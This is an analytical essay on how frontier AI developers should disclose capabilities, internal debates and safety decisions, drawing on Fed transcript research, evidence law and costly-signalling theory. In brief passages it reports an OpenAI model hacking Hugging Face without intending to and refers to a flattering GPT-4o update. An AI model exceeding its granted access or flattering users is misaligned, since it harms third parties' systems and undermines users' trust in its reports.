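| Proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Announce major capabilities when they first appear | OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its critical threshold for cyberattacks. California and New York tie public reports to a model's release, not to the discovery of a capability. |
| Publish the model's intended goals and principles | OpenAI and Anthropic do this voluntarily, as they already did in 2024. |
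| Publish safety cases | Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. |
| Protect whistleblowers | California protects some safety staff who report to the authorities or inside the company. |

The largest gap is in early warning, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose what these models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and who oversees them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the new laws are too recent for anyone to assess in detail how they will affect companies' practices or actual harm.

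Developers have some reason to support mild disclosure rules. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues that such rules could give policymakers the evidence to decide whether further regulation is warranted. This is sensible, but it gives a developer that wants to avoid further regulation a reason to publish evidence that makes regulation look unnecessary.

The argument that the public needs to prepare supports promptly disclosing what a company's AI systems can do and its criteria for releasing them. Minutes of internal debates would add little, since they describe a decision already made. An internal objection could still be useful if it predicted a danger that the official assessment had missed.

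### Seeing without being able to change anything

All three arguments depend on somebody being able to use what a company publishes. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and society, question this in *Seeing without knowing*. They were writing about algorithms, but much of their critique applies equally to companies. People often assume that seeing inside a system means being able to govern it. If wrongdoing continues after everybody has seen it, the public may just become more cynical. Exposure also cannot shame everyone. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, have so far done well despite calls for openness.

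Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency leaves individuals to find the information, understand it and act on it. Someone who reads that a developer launched a chatbot over its testers' objections can cancel her subscription, but that won't protect her if the danger is that someone else will use the same model to attack her hospital.

If an AI company published the reasons for its decisions and its test results, an injured person could use them in court to show that the company knew of a danger and rejected a sensible precaution. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI safety standards already carry legal weight in America, because courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common in an industry. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and a company might not be able to pay for a catastrophe.

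Outside reviewers could act before a release if they had enough power. *Transparent to whom?* argues that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience, and professional reviewers are better placed to be that audience than most readers of a system card. But they depend heavily on the companies they review. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Total research transparency would be nice*, complains that evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, must justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish.

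Ananny and Crawford's critique is therefore a good reason to combine disclosure with liability or independent review, and it also weakens the case for publishing minutes. If a judge or reviewer can demand the full record and act on it, the public can make do with the company's reasons and the reviewer's findings. That works only if the company has kept a record. Anthropic has proposed a law requiring developers to keep copies of their safety frameworks for at least five years. This would preserve the rules that applied to a launch, but not what staff said when deciding whether to go ahead.

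## Reasons for keeping methods and debates private

A developer may have good reasons not to publish its full record of how it decided to launch a model. Staff might speak less frankly if they expected strangers to read their words. Attackers could use some of the technical details, competitors could copy others, and opposing lawyers could quote almost anything. A company trying to hide bad behaviour would give the same reasons, so it matters how much of the record each reason really covers.

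### Candour

People who know that strangers will read their words may say what makes them look competent instead of what they think. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat modeled when this is likely. In the model, an audience tries to judge the ability of an expert who has private information. The audience always benefits from seeing how the expert's decisions turn out, but seeing the decisions themselves can do harm, because the expert may then ignore useful private information and act as people expect an able expert to act.

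Suppose that one new AI model in ten is dangerous and that half of all safety reviewers are competent. Competent reviewers always judge correctly. The others guess, so they call half of all models dangerous. No reviewer knows whether she is competent. The company should take a warning seriously, because it raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 25%. But most warnings come from guessers, so a reader who sees only the warning should conclude that the reviewer has a one in six chance of being competent. If she had called the model safe, the chance would have been almost two in three. A reviewer who wants to look competent will therefore keep her warning to herself.

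If every reviewer does this, the company stops getting warnings. Readers are also harmed, because all the reviewers give the same answer and nobody can tell which of them are competent. Prat identifies both harms.

The problem wouldn't arise if half of all models were dangerous, because able reviewers would then raise alarms as often as guessers, and an alarm would damage nobody's reputation. In an earlier version of the paper, Prat (2002) also found that publishing decisions and publishing their consequences complement each other. A reviewer has more reason to speak up if readers will later learn whether she was right. That wouldn't be enough to make her speak up in this example, where three alarms in four are false, but it would be if nine reviewers in ten were able.

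### What happened at the Federal Reserve

Researchers could test this idea on the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, because most of its members were long unaware that transcripts of their meetings were kept. As Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) describe in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open, most members learned that staff had typed up the tapes and kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones.

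Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had argued against publication. He told Congress that the committee could not work well if members had to worry that their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" would become public.

Members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee thought they were speaking privately until 1993, when they learned that transcripts of their meetings would eventually be published. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared meetings before and after this change, using transcripts from 1989 to 1997. At each meeting, Chairman Alan Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members gave their opinions, and the committee voted. The study recorded whether each speaker disagreed with Greenspan. Members were less likely to voice disagreement after 1993, even after allowing for the state of the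 economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts.

The Fed had published votes all along, so if the transcripts were what made people more careful about speaking, the change should not have affected how they voted. Meade and Stasavage report in a summary of their paper that it had no effect on votes.

The raw counts are less clear-cut. In *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) compiled them from Meade's data, counting only voting members and leaving out 1993 itself.

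| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions given | 325 | 320 |
| Spoken disagreements with Greenspan | 48 | 27 |
| – by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Votes against his proposal | 35 | 13 |
| – by governors | 16 | 2 |

Votes against Greenspan fell by 63%, more than the 44% fall in spoken disagreement. Publishing the transcripts gave members no obvious new reason to change their votes, so they may just have agreed more in the later years. Meade and Stasavage's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how well they controlled for other changes.

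Swank and colleagues think much of the debate had moved to conversations that weren't taped, as Greenspan had predicted. Laurence Meyer, a Fed governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan used to visit the governors before committee meetings to explain his views. Later the governors discussed policy at their own meeting the day before, which Meyer called "a much truer give-and-take". The presidents of the regional reserve banks, who also sit on the committee, took no part in those talks. The presidents' spoken disagreements fell from 31 to 22, a much smaller drop than the governors'. This fits the explanation, but Meyer joined too late to say whether the private talks had begun because of the transcripts.

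If people can move a debate this easily, a rule that developers must publish their minutes might produce dull minutes and a busier corridor.

People who make decisions in secret still worry about how they look. In a mathematical model by Swank and colleagues, able experts tend to agree with each other, so a united committee looks competent. If the public knows that a committee of three ought to change its policy only when all three members favour it, a change looks like proof that they agreed. Members who care enough about their image may approve a change when only two are in favour, since nobody outside can see the third member's doubts. Swank and colleagues conclude that citizens are right to be suspicious of decisions made in secret.

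### Fewer questions and better preparation

Hansen and colleagues studied the same change at the Fed but looked for benefits as well as harm. They used software to sort members' words into topics, and counted the statements, questions and numbers they used. They analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members describe the state of the economy, using remarks they can prepare in advance. In the second, they react to the chairman's proposal.

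In the policy discussion, the average member spoke 30% more words after 1993 but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members also cited 45% more numbers. They seem to have switched from talking to each other to reading out speeches.

Some of this could have other causes. For example, the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which might have removed short interruptions. The researchers therefore compared newcomers with veterans, expecting people who still have a reputation to make to react more strongly to an audience. They estimated the difference between a newcomer's reaction and that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before 1993.

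In the discussion of the economy, newcomers cited 48% more numbers than the comparison would otherwise predict and covered a wider range of topics, apparently because they had done more homework. In the policy discussion, by the same comparison, they made 34% fewer statements, asked 52% fewer questions, and were slightly more likely to go along with Greenspan. When the researchers repeated the exercise with a made-up date in 1990, almost all these differences disappeared.

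The result on going along with Greenspan is also shaky, because it relies on a computer's estimate of who was disagreeing. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's record of spoken disagreement instead, the gap between newcomers and veterans was no longer statistically significant.

Hansen and colleagues tested whether better preparation or conformity had the larger effect by measuring whether other members later took up topics that a newcomer had raised. Newcomers became more influential, and their influence over what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting rose by between just under 2% and about 12%, depending on the method. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. However, members can take up a topic without learning anything from the person who raised it, and the researchers don't claim that the Fed set better interest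 rates as a result.

The drop in questions is probably the most worrying finding for an AI developer. Asking in a launch meeting whether anyone has tried the chatbot on teenagers may do more good than giving a polished speech. A developer's staff also have more to fear than the Fed's governors, whose full term is 14 years. But staff who object to a launch already do so in front of the executives who set their pay, so their private discussions may not be very frank. Keeping the public out doesn't solve this problem of conformity inside the company.

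### The government's privilege

The worry about candour is much older than the Fed's transcripts. Meade and Stasavage recall that James Madison thought secrecy had been critical to the success of the 1787 convention that wrote the American constitution.

American law gives the federal government a limited right, called the deliberative process privilege, to keep such discussions private. An agency can withhold a document written before a decision to help reach it, such as a memo recommending one option over another. The Supreme Court explained the reason for such secrecy in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), a case about recordings of President Nixon's conversations. It observed that people who expect their remarks to become public may "temper candor with a concern for appearances". The Court still ordered Nixon to hand over the tapes, because prosecutors needed them for a criminal trial.

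The privilege has other limits. Agencies must usually release facts they can separate from the advice. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the privilege does not cover documents explaining a decision the agency has already made, and that an agency cannot withhold a memo it has openly adopted as its reasoning. Since 2016, the privilege has not applied to records that are at least 25 years old when requested.

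Private companies have no equivalent of the government's rules protecting internal deliberations. A developer that asked for the same protection would get less secrecy than it might expect. For the flattering GPT-4o update, the rules would protect the testers' emails to their managers but not the test results or the final reasons for launching. The government is also easier to hold to account, since voters can remove its leaders and courts can overturn regulations that an agency has failed to explain.

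### Reasons that outsiders cannot follow

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks that public scrutiny can make decisions worse, as well as the discussions behind them. *Transparency Is Surveillance* (Nguyen, 2022) starts from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's complaint that demands for openness lead people to invent reasons to give the public. Nguyen adds that experts often have reasons only other experts can follow. If they must justify themselves to everyone else, they will feel pressure to do only what they can explain, and the public will lose some of the benefit of their expertise.

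For example, an executive who cancelled the GPT-4o launch because testers felt that something was off would have had trouble explaining this to a journalist, whereas one who went ahead could point to the successful trial with users. Figures are easier to defend than hunches, so the same pressure to justify decisions publicly may explain why Fed officials used more numbers in their debates after 1993.

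However, privacy did not protect expert judgment in this case. OpenAI gave the trial results more weight than the testers' judgment, and it did not promise to give expert judgment more weight until it publicly explained its mistake.

Nguyen accepts that openness exposes bias and corruption, and expects any compromise between openness and expertise to be painful. The right compromise depends on how likely the experts are to be biased. At an AI developer, many of the people judging whether a product is safe own shares that could lose value if they judge it unsafe. That is a good reason to tolerate some loss of expertise, though a company could reduce the loss by letting its testers say "it felt wrong and we don't know why" and publishing that as a reason.

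### Security

Some information is dangerous in itself. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected, and that the findings were no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries.

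The companies also told readers to move quickly to the newer standards, as the government had urged. This was a sensible choice of what to publish, because a bank can replace its old cryptography without knowing how to break it, which is what a thief would need to know.

In July, Anthropic had been much more open about two other attacks. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use at the time. The two cases suggest that Anthropic decides how much to reveal based on who could be hurt, which is some evidence that it doesn't use security as an excuse to withhold everything.

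Withholding details can also alarm the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes a "messy and confusing disclosure process" in which people online, lacking details, made increasingly dire guesses. Some feared that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. More detail might have calmed people, though the public can also misread alarming results that are reported in detail.

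Outsiders also had to take the reassurance largely on trust. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), some attacks are easier for experts to check than others. If an attack runs in a few hours, the discoverers can hand over the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers the keys. An attack that only makes code-breaking somewhat faster may need a computer-checked proof, and human experts then have to confirm that it proves the right claim. Both kinds of check require showing the method to somebody, though not necessarily to the public. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and agreed that there was no immediate threat.

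Security is a much better reason for withholding the method than for withholding how the decision was made. The companies wrote that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government, but because they withheld the timeline, readers can't tell whether that meant two days or two months. Exact dates might help an attacker a little, by suggesting how long a similar model would need to find the same flaws. An account of whether anyone had wanted to tell the public sooner would help an attacker much less. In the same statement, the companies also argue against slowing down legitimate research of this kind. Both companies benefit from that position, so it would be useful to know what their staff had said about the risks.

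### Trade secrets and embarrassment

Companies also have a fair claim to keep private what they paid to discover. If a developer spends a year finding a cheaper way to train a model and must publish the method, its competitors benefit without the expense, and companies have less reason to fund such research. American law protects such trade secrets. It defines them roughly as information that is valuable because others don't have it and that the owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

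A company can benefit from keeping both trade secrets and embarrassing information private, so the two are easy to confuse. One way to tell them apart is to ask what a competitor could do with the information. A competitor that learned what mix of data Claude was trained on could build a better model. If it learned that Anthropic's staff had objected to a launch, it could at most tell customers.

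OpenAI has published at least one admission that was awkward but would not help anyone train a model. In July 2026 its models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the following month OpenAI conceded in a report that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Records of real meetings will usually contain both kinds of information. A manager might argue for launching in May because a competitor is expected to launch in June, and also mention that a new training method has cut costs by a third. The company could reasonably remove the training method. Its guess about the competitor is also sensitive until June, but after that it is mainly evidence of how much competition influenced the launch. Proportions are often safer to publish than totals. When Jan Leike complained that his safety team was short of computing power, OpenAI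 could have said what share the team was getting without revealing how much the company had.

A company might object that embarrassment also costs it money. In the example of the tax chatbot, a competitor could advertise that its own product had never approved an illegal deduction, even if the competitor had never checked. The company that tested its chatbot and published the results would then lose customers to one that did neither. This is a problem for any developer that acts alone, and a good argument for making every developer publish the same things. It doesn't justify silence across the industry, because customers should be able to avoid a faulty product.

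### Statements as evidence

Plaintiffs may use anything a developer publishes against it in court. On 12 November 2026 a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, seeking to stop them from developing more advanced models. The suit cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026).

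The nonprofits would have had less to quote from an executive who had never mentioned the danger. If the suit succeeds, or is merely expensive to defend, company lawyers will have a stronger case for telling executives to say less. The public might then lose warnings it needs in order to prepare.

Regulators can have a similar effect. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The commission can act against deceptive practices, which can include breaking a public promise, so a developer that publishes detailed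 safety commitments gives it more to check than one that publishes none.

But a private document can still end up in court. Greg Brockman never published the journal in which he wondered how to make a billion dollars, but Musk's lawyers obtained it. The commission can likewise demand unpublished papers. The surest protection is to avoid writing things down or to route them through lawyers, since confidential requests for legal advice are generally privileged. Both habits would make it harder for a company to learn from its mistakes.

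Publishing an internal warning does increase the company's risk of being sued in one way, because some injured customers would sue if they knew the company had been warned. For those customers, this is one of the best reasons to publish.

American law already gives some protection to people who fix a fault. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, someone who falls down a shop's stairs can't prove negligence by showing that the owner added a handrail afterwards. The rule exists partly to encourage such repairs. Legislators could give published accounts of safety failures comparable protection, though they would have to ensure that a company couldn't make damaging facts unusable as evidence just by including them.

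### Testing the remedies

A developer has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It could delay publication, remove sensitive passages, have an independent person read and summarise the record, or show it only to a regulator. The table gives a rough judgment of how well each option would address each legitimate concern.

| Concern | Delay | Redaction | Independent summary | Regulator only |
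|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | A little | Partly, if it hides names | Mostly | Mostly |
| Security | Yes, once the weakness is fixed | Yes, for methods | Yes, with an expert reader | Yes, if the regulator is secure |
| Trade secrets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal exposure | Only after the time to sue runs out | Hardly | Only with legal protection | Not from the regulator |

Delaying publication protects candour less than one might hope. Fed policymakers changed how they spoke even though their words would not be published for five years, presumably because they expected their careers and reputations to last longer than that. Records released after a long delay are also useful mainly to historians. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras et al., 2025), for example, is based on transcripts of Fed meetings from 1966 to 1990.

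The Bank of England found a better compromise. According to Hansen and colleagues, its interest-rate committee used to debate freely on the first day of its meetings and read out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, after an eight-year delay. Members can still discuss half-formed ideas in private, and they still have a reason to prepare. A developer could do this with little effort by asking each person responsible for a launch to write a page stating their position before the final decision, and publishing those pages after a much shorter delay.

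Redaction works well when the sensitive part is a method or a number, but it is open to abuse because the company decides what to remove. To address this, New York's new transparency law requires developers to describe and justify what they remove from their reports. Removing names is less reliable, because if only three people tested a feature, their manager can probably guess which of them objected.

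An independent reader could describe a serious objection and management's answer without quoting anyone. Such a report would also capture disagreements that formal votes miss. Corrected figures for 1989 to 1997 in Meade's *The FOMC* (2005) show that voting members disagreed aloud with Greenspan's interest-rate proposal 11.8% of the time but cast only 7.5% of their votes against his policy. Meade also cites research showing that Supreme Court justices in the late nineteenth century dissented in 40% of private votes but only 9% of published decisions. A developer that published only formal dissents might therefore look far more united than it was.

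The reader must be free to publish, though. OpenAI's board hired a law firm to review Altman's dismissal and then released only a summary, so outsiders couldn't tell which of the firm's findings the company had left out. Air-crash investigation offers a better model. America's National Transportation Safety Board, a government agency, publishes its own conclusions about the causes of accidents. People suing for damages can't use the board's report as evidence, although they can use its investigators' factual findings. An AI equivalent would let the public read about a failure while removing part of the company's legal reason for hiding it.

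Showing the record only to a regulator is the safest option for dangerous methods, but the least useful for public understanding. It also requires the public to trust the regulator instead of the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the American government closely about what to disclose about the cryptographic weaknesses. The National Security Agency, which led the government's public warning, both protects American networks and breaks foreign codes, so it may sometimes prefer that a weakness stay secret. There is little reason to show the record only to a regulator when a decision involves no such danger.

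Developers have good reason to withhold methods for as long as attackers could use them, and techniques and plans for as long as rivals could. The need for candour in internal debate justifies withholding names and word-for-word records, but not the arguments themselves. Fear of lawsuits explains much corporate silence and is the hardest concern to remove, but it is mostly a reason to change the rules of evidence.

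The tax company, for instance, could publish the testers' finding that its chatbot approved illegal deductions in 12 of 200 trials, the fix they proposed, what it would cost and why the company rejected it. It could leave out the testers' names and the exact prompts that led to the approvals. The company's sales forecast would be little use to competitors after the filing season. But a customer fined for one of those deductions would still find the account very useful in court.

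## When a company's disclosure is good evidence of its motives

A developer that keeps some things private, even for good reasons, chooses what its readers see. Readers can still learn something about its motives by asking how likely it would have been to publish the same thing if it cared only about money.

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures and later work, Onora O'Neill, the philosopher who complained that demands for openness lead people to invent reasons, argues that people should aim for well-placed trust rather than simply more trust. That means trusting those who deserve it and distrusting those who don't. To do this, people need information they can find, understand and check. A biosecurity expert can assess parts of Anthropic's 200-page system card, but a nurse who uses a medical chatbot probably can't, and would do better with one figure that somebody competent had checked.

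In a 2013 talk, O'Neill said that people give good evidence of their trustworthiness when they make themselves vulnerable to those they deal with. Her example was a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The offer would cost the shop a lot if its socks were bad, so customers can infer that the socks are probably good. A developer that publishes a statement of its values usually takes no such risk.

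### What silence means

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, suspicious customers can make companies publish even bad news.

Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each company knows its score and can prove it. Customers at first assume that a silent company is average, at 50. Every company above 50 then gains by publishing. Once they all have, only companies between 0 and 50 are silent, so customers should lower their guess to 25. Companies between 25 and 50 now gain by publishing, which lowers the guess to 12.5, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. It ends with every company publishing except the very worst, so customers can conclude that a silent company has one of the worst records.

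AI developers leave more than half of the Foundation Model Transparency Index unanswered, so unravelling has not happened there. One possible reason is that customers can't tell whether a silent company has anything to disclose. If half of all companies had never measured their safety, and customers couldn't tell which, they would guess that a silent company scored about 41. Companies with lower scores could then stay silent and be mistaken for companies with no score. Publishing may also harm a company through lawsuits or lost secrets. If that harm were equivalent to losing ten points, companies scoring below 20 would stay silent.

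The argument also assumes that companies can't lie and that customers are suspicious enough of silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the second assumption in a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player guessed the number and earned more for accuracy, while the first earned more when the guess was high. The first players tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones, but many guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback about the true numbers. The public seldom gets such feedback about AI developers.

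Withholding information is most suspicious when a company certainly has it and could easily publish it. For instance, OpenAI must know roughly what share of its computing power went to the Superalignment team, and its failure to publish the figure is fair evidence that the figure is embarrassing. The lack of published minutes from launch meetings is weaker evidence. A company may not have kept any, and no developer publishes them, so their absence doesn't distinguish one developer from another.

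### Cheap words and costly acts

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much a reader should learn from a disclosure. In an invented example, 20 of 100 companies put safety first and 80 put profit first, so a reader who knows nothing else about one of them should give it a 20% chance of putting safety first.

The company then publishes an essay about its ethical struggles. Among safety-first companies, 90% would do this, but so would 70% of profit-first companies, because an essay is easy to write and good for their reputation. That makes 18 safety-first companies and 56 profit-first ones, so the reader's belief that the company is safety-first should rise only to about 24%. Giving up a large contract for safety reasons would be stronger evidence, because 50% of safety-first companies would do it but only 5% of profit-first ones. If the company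 did that instead, the reader's belief should rise to about 71%.

| What the company does | Safety-first companies (of 20) | Profit-first companies (of 80) | Chance that it puts safety first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the essay | 18 | 56 | 24% |
| Publishes no essay | 2 | 24 | 8% |
| Gives up the contract | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Keeps the contract | 10 | 76 | 12% |

With these figures, a company loses more by not publishing the essay than it gains by publishing it. If nearly all companies publish such essays, a company may need one just to avoid looking worse than the rest.

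Ten essays should not persuade a reader much more than one, because a company that would write one essay to help its reputation would probably write ten. If she treated each essay as independent evidence, her belief would rise above 75%, higher than after the sacrifice.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that he and his colleagues had "grappled with this duality of risk and benefit" since founding Anthropic, and had tried to put "prudence over profit". He may well be sincere, but an insincere chief executive could have written the same sentences. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa on an earlier call by Anthropic for a way to slow AI down. Giansiracusa had read Amodei's posts and still thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

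Giving up the contract is what political scientists call a costly signal, an act that shows intent because a company without that intent would find it too expensive. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI. It defines costly signals a little differently, as statements or actions that will cost the sender something if it backs down, and describes four kinds:

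- A company ties its hands by making a public commitment, as OpenAI did when it promised to let deception block a launch.
- It sinks costs by paying at the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- It accepts instalment costs by agreeing to pay later, for example for continuing checks on its AI systems.
- It takes on reducible costs by paying now for something that may later pay for itself, such as research into models whose workings people can interpret.

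The brief described Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude as a costly signal, because the company gave up a chance to launch before its competitors. Helen Toner, one of the brief's three authors, was on OpenAI's board when it came out, and Altman complained to her that it criticised OpenAI and favoured Anthropic.

A public commitment is only as convincing as the penalty for breaking it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and many outsiders thought it had broken its word. That November it still completed what *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) called a "blockbuster IPO", so any financial penalty can't have been very large. Readers should therefore give the next such pledge, from any developer, less weight than they gave that one.

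A disclosure is good evidence of ethical motives only if it is less attractive to a company that cares only about profit than to one that also cares about ethics. High cost doesn't guarantee this, since both kinds of company would spend $50 million on advertisements about safety if the advertisements brought in $100 million. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a company's statement of its ethics can't by itself signal ethical intent. The statement would have to go along reliably with ethical behaviour, so it matters how easily a company could make the same statement without behaving ethically. Rosenstock adds that a company may be unable to afford expensive signals if it is to survive against its competitors.

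*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices help a company recruit. When candidates join Anthropic because of a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in it. If he is right, this is good for safety, but it makes responsible practices weaker evidence of motive, because a company that wanted only to hire the best engineers would adopt them too.

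### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. He also said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

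Some of the coverage made it hard to tell what Anthropic had given up. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a delay in releasing a finished model, but they were a delay in starting pretraining. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model. Pausing a release costs a company sales immediately, whereas starting pretraining late mainly threatens its position months later.

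Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Anthropic also said that it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop its successors. The group expects this to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

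These estimates cover the effect on dangerous capabilities, not what Anthropic gives up, but the two are connected. If the pretraining delay barely slows Anthropic's progress towards more powerful models, the company gives up little of its competitive position, though it may still lose revenue because its next product is ready later.

Investors do not seem to have expected a large loss. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's price is weak evidence, since it can reflect other news, such as that weekend's rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption. But a company that expected its shares to rise would have had a selfish reason to make the same announcement.

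Anthropic had other selfish reasons. A thief who stole its weights would have its most valuable product, and customers prefer a model that does what they ask. The company was also under public pressure. Nolan notes that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, a few days after a coalition declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company.

Readers of the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) argued over whether the pause was real. One wondered if it was "safety-washing", because Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and been about to spend the time and computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that the company was making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work. A third expected someone to blow the whistle if the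 pause were a cover for racing ahead.

The transfers are probably better evidence than the delay. Amodei said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Anthropic gives up these people's work on new models for as long as the transfers last.

To apply the earlier arithmetic to the delay, a reader might guess that 60% of safety-first companies in Anthropic's position would have announced it, and 30% of profit-first ones. Her estimate of the chance that Anthropic puts safety first would then rise from 20% to 33%. If she thought good publicity would offset nearly all of the delay's harm to the business, she might raise the figure for profit-first companies to 50%, and her estimate would rise only to 23%. Most of the argument about what the delay reveals is about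 how many profit-first companies would have done the same. The starting point also matters, since a reader who began at 50% would move to 67% on the first set of guesses.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also contained his proposals for new laws governing developers of frontier models. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. He also wants the government to have the power to block training or releases.

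David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called this obvious "regulatory capture". The term usually means that an industry has come to control its regulator, but VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks was complaining about rules that giants can afford and start-ups can't. He argued that big labs could absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

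His point about fixed costs is sound. A $10 million evaluation would hardly affect Anthropic but could bankrupt a start-up. However, Amodei's passages on evaluators and waiting periods are about frontier companies, and few start-ups are in that group. The waiting period would most constrain the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. There is also a case for the rules that doesn't depend on Anthropic's interests. Lifland's group thinks AI research should pause as soon as possible and disagrees with Amodei about much else, but it supports the risk assessments, the testing and the evaluators.

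According to Lotz, Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. A company looking for one cheap set of rules would ask Congress to override the states. Sacks could reply that fifty sets of rules also favour companies with large legal departments. But if he would call both a lenient law and a strict one regulatory capture, his accusation is no better evidence of Anthropic's motives than an essay that any company would publish.

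David Karpf, another critic, chose a more revealing test. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed in September that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers of AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". A delay would have been strong evidence of sincerity because it would have been expensive and hard to explain by profit. Not delaying is weaker evidence of insincerity, because a sincere company might also have sold shares if it believed that its mission needed the money.

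### Selective disclosure and ethics washing

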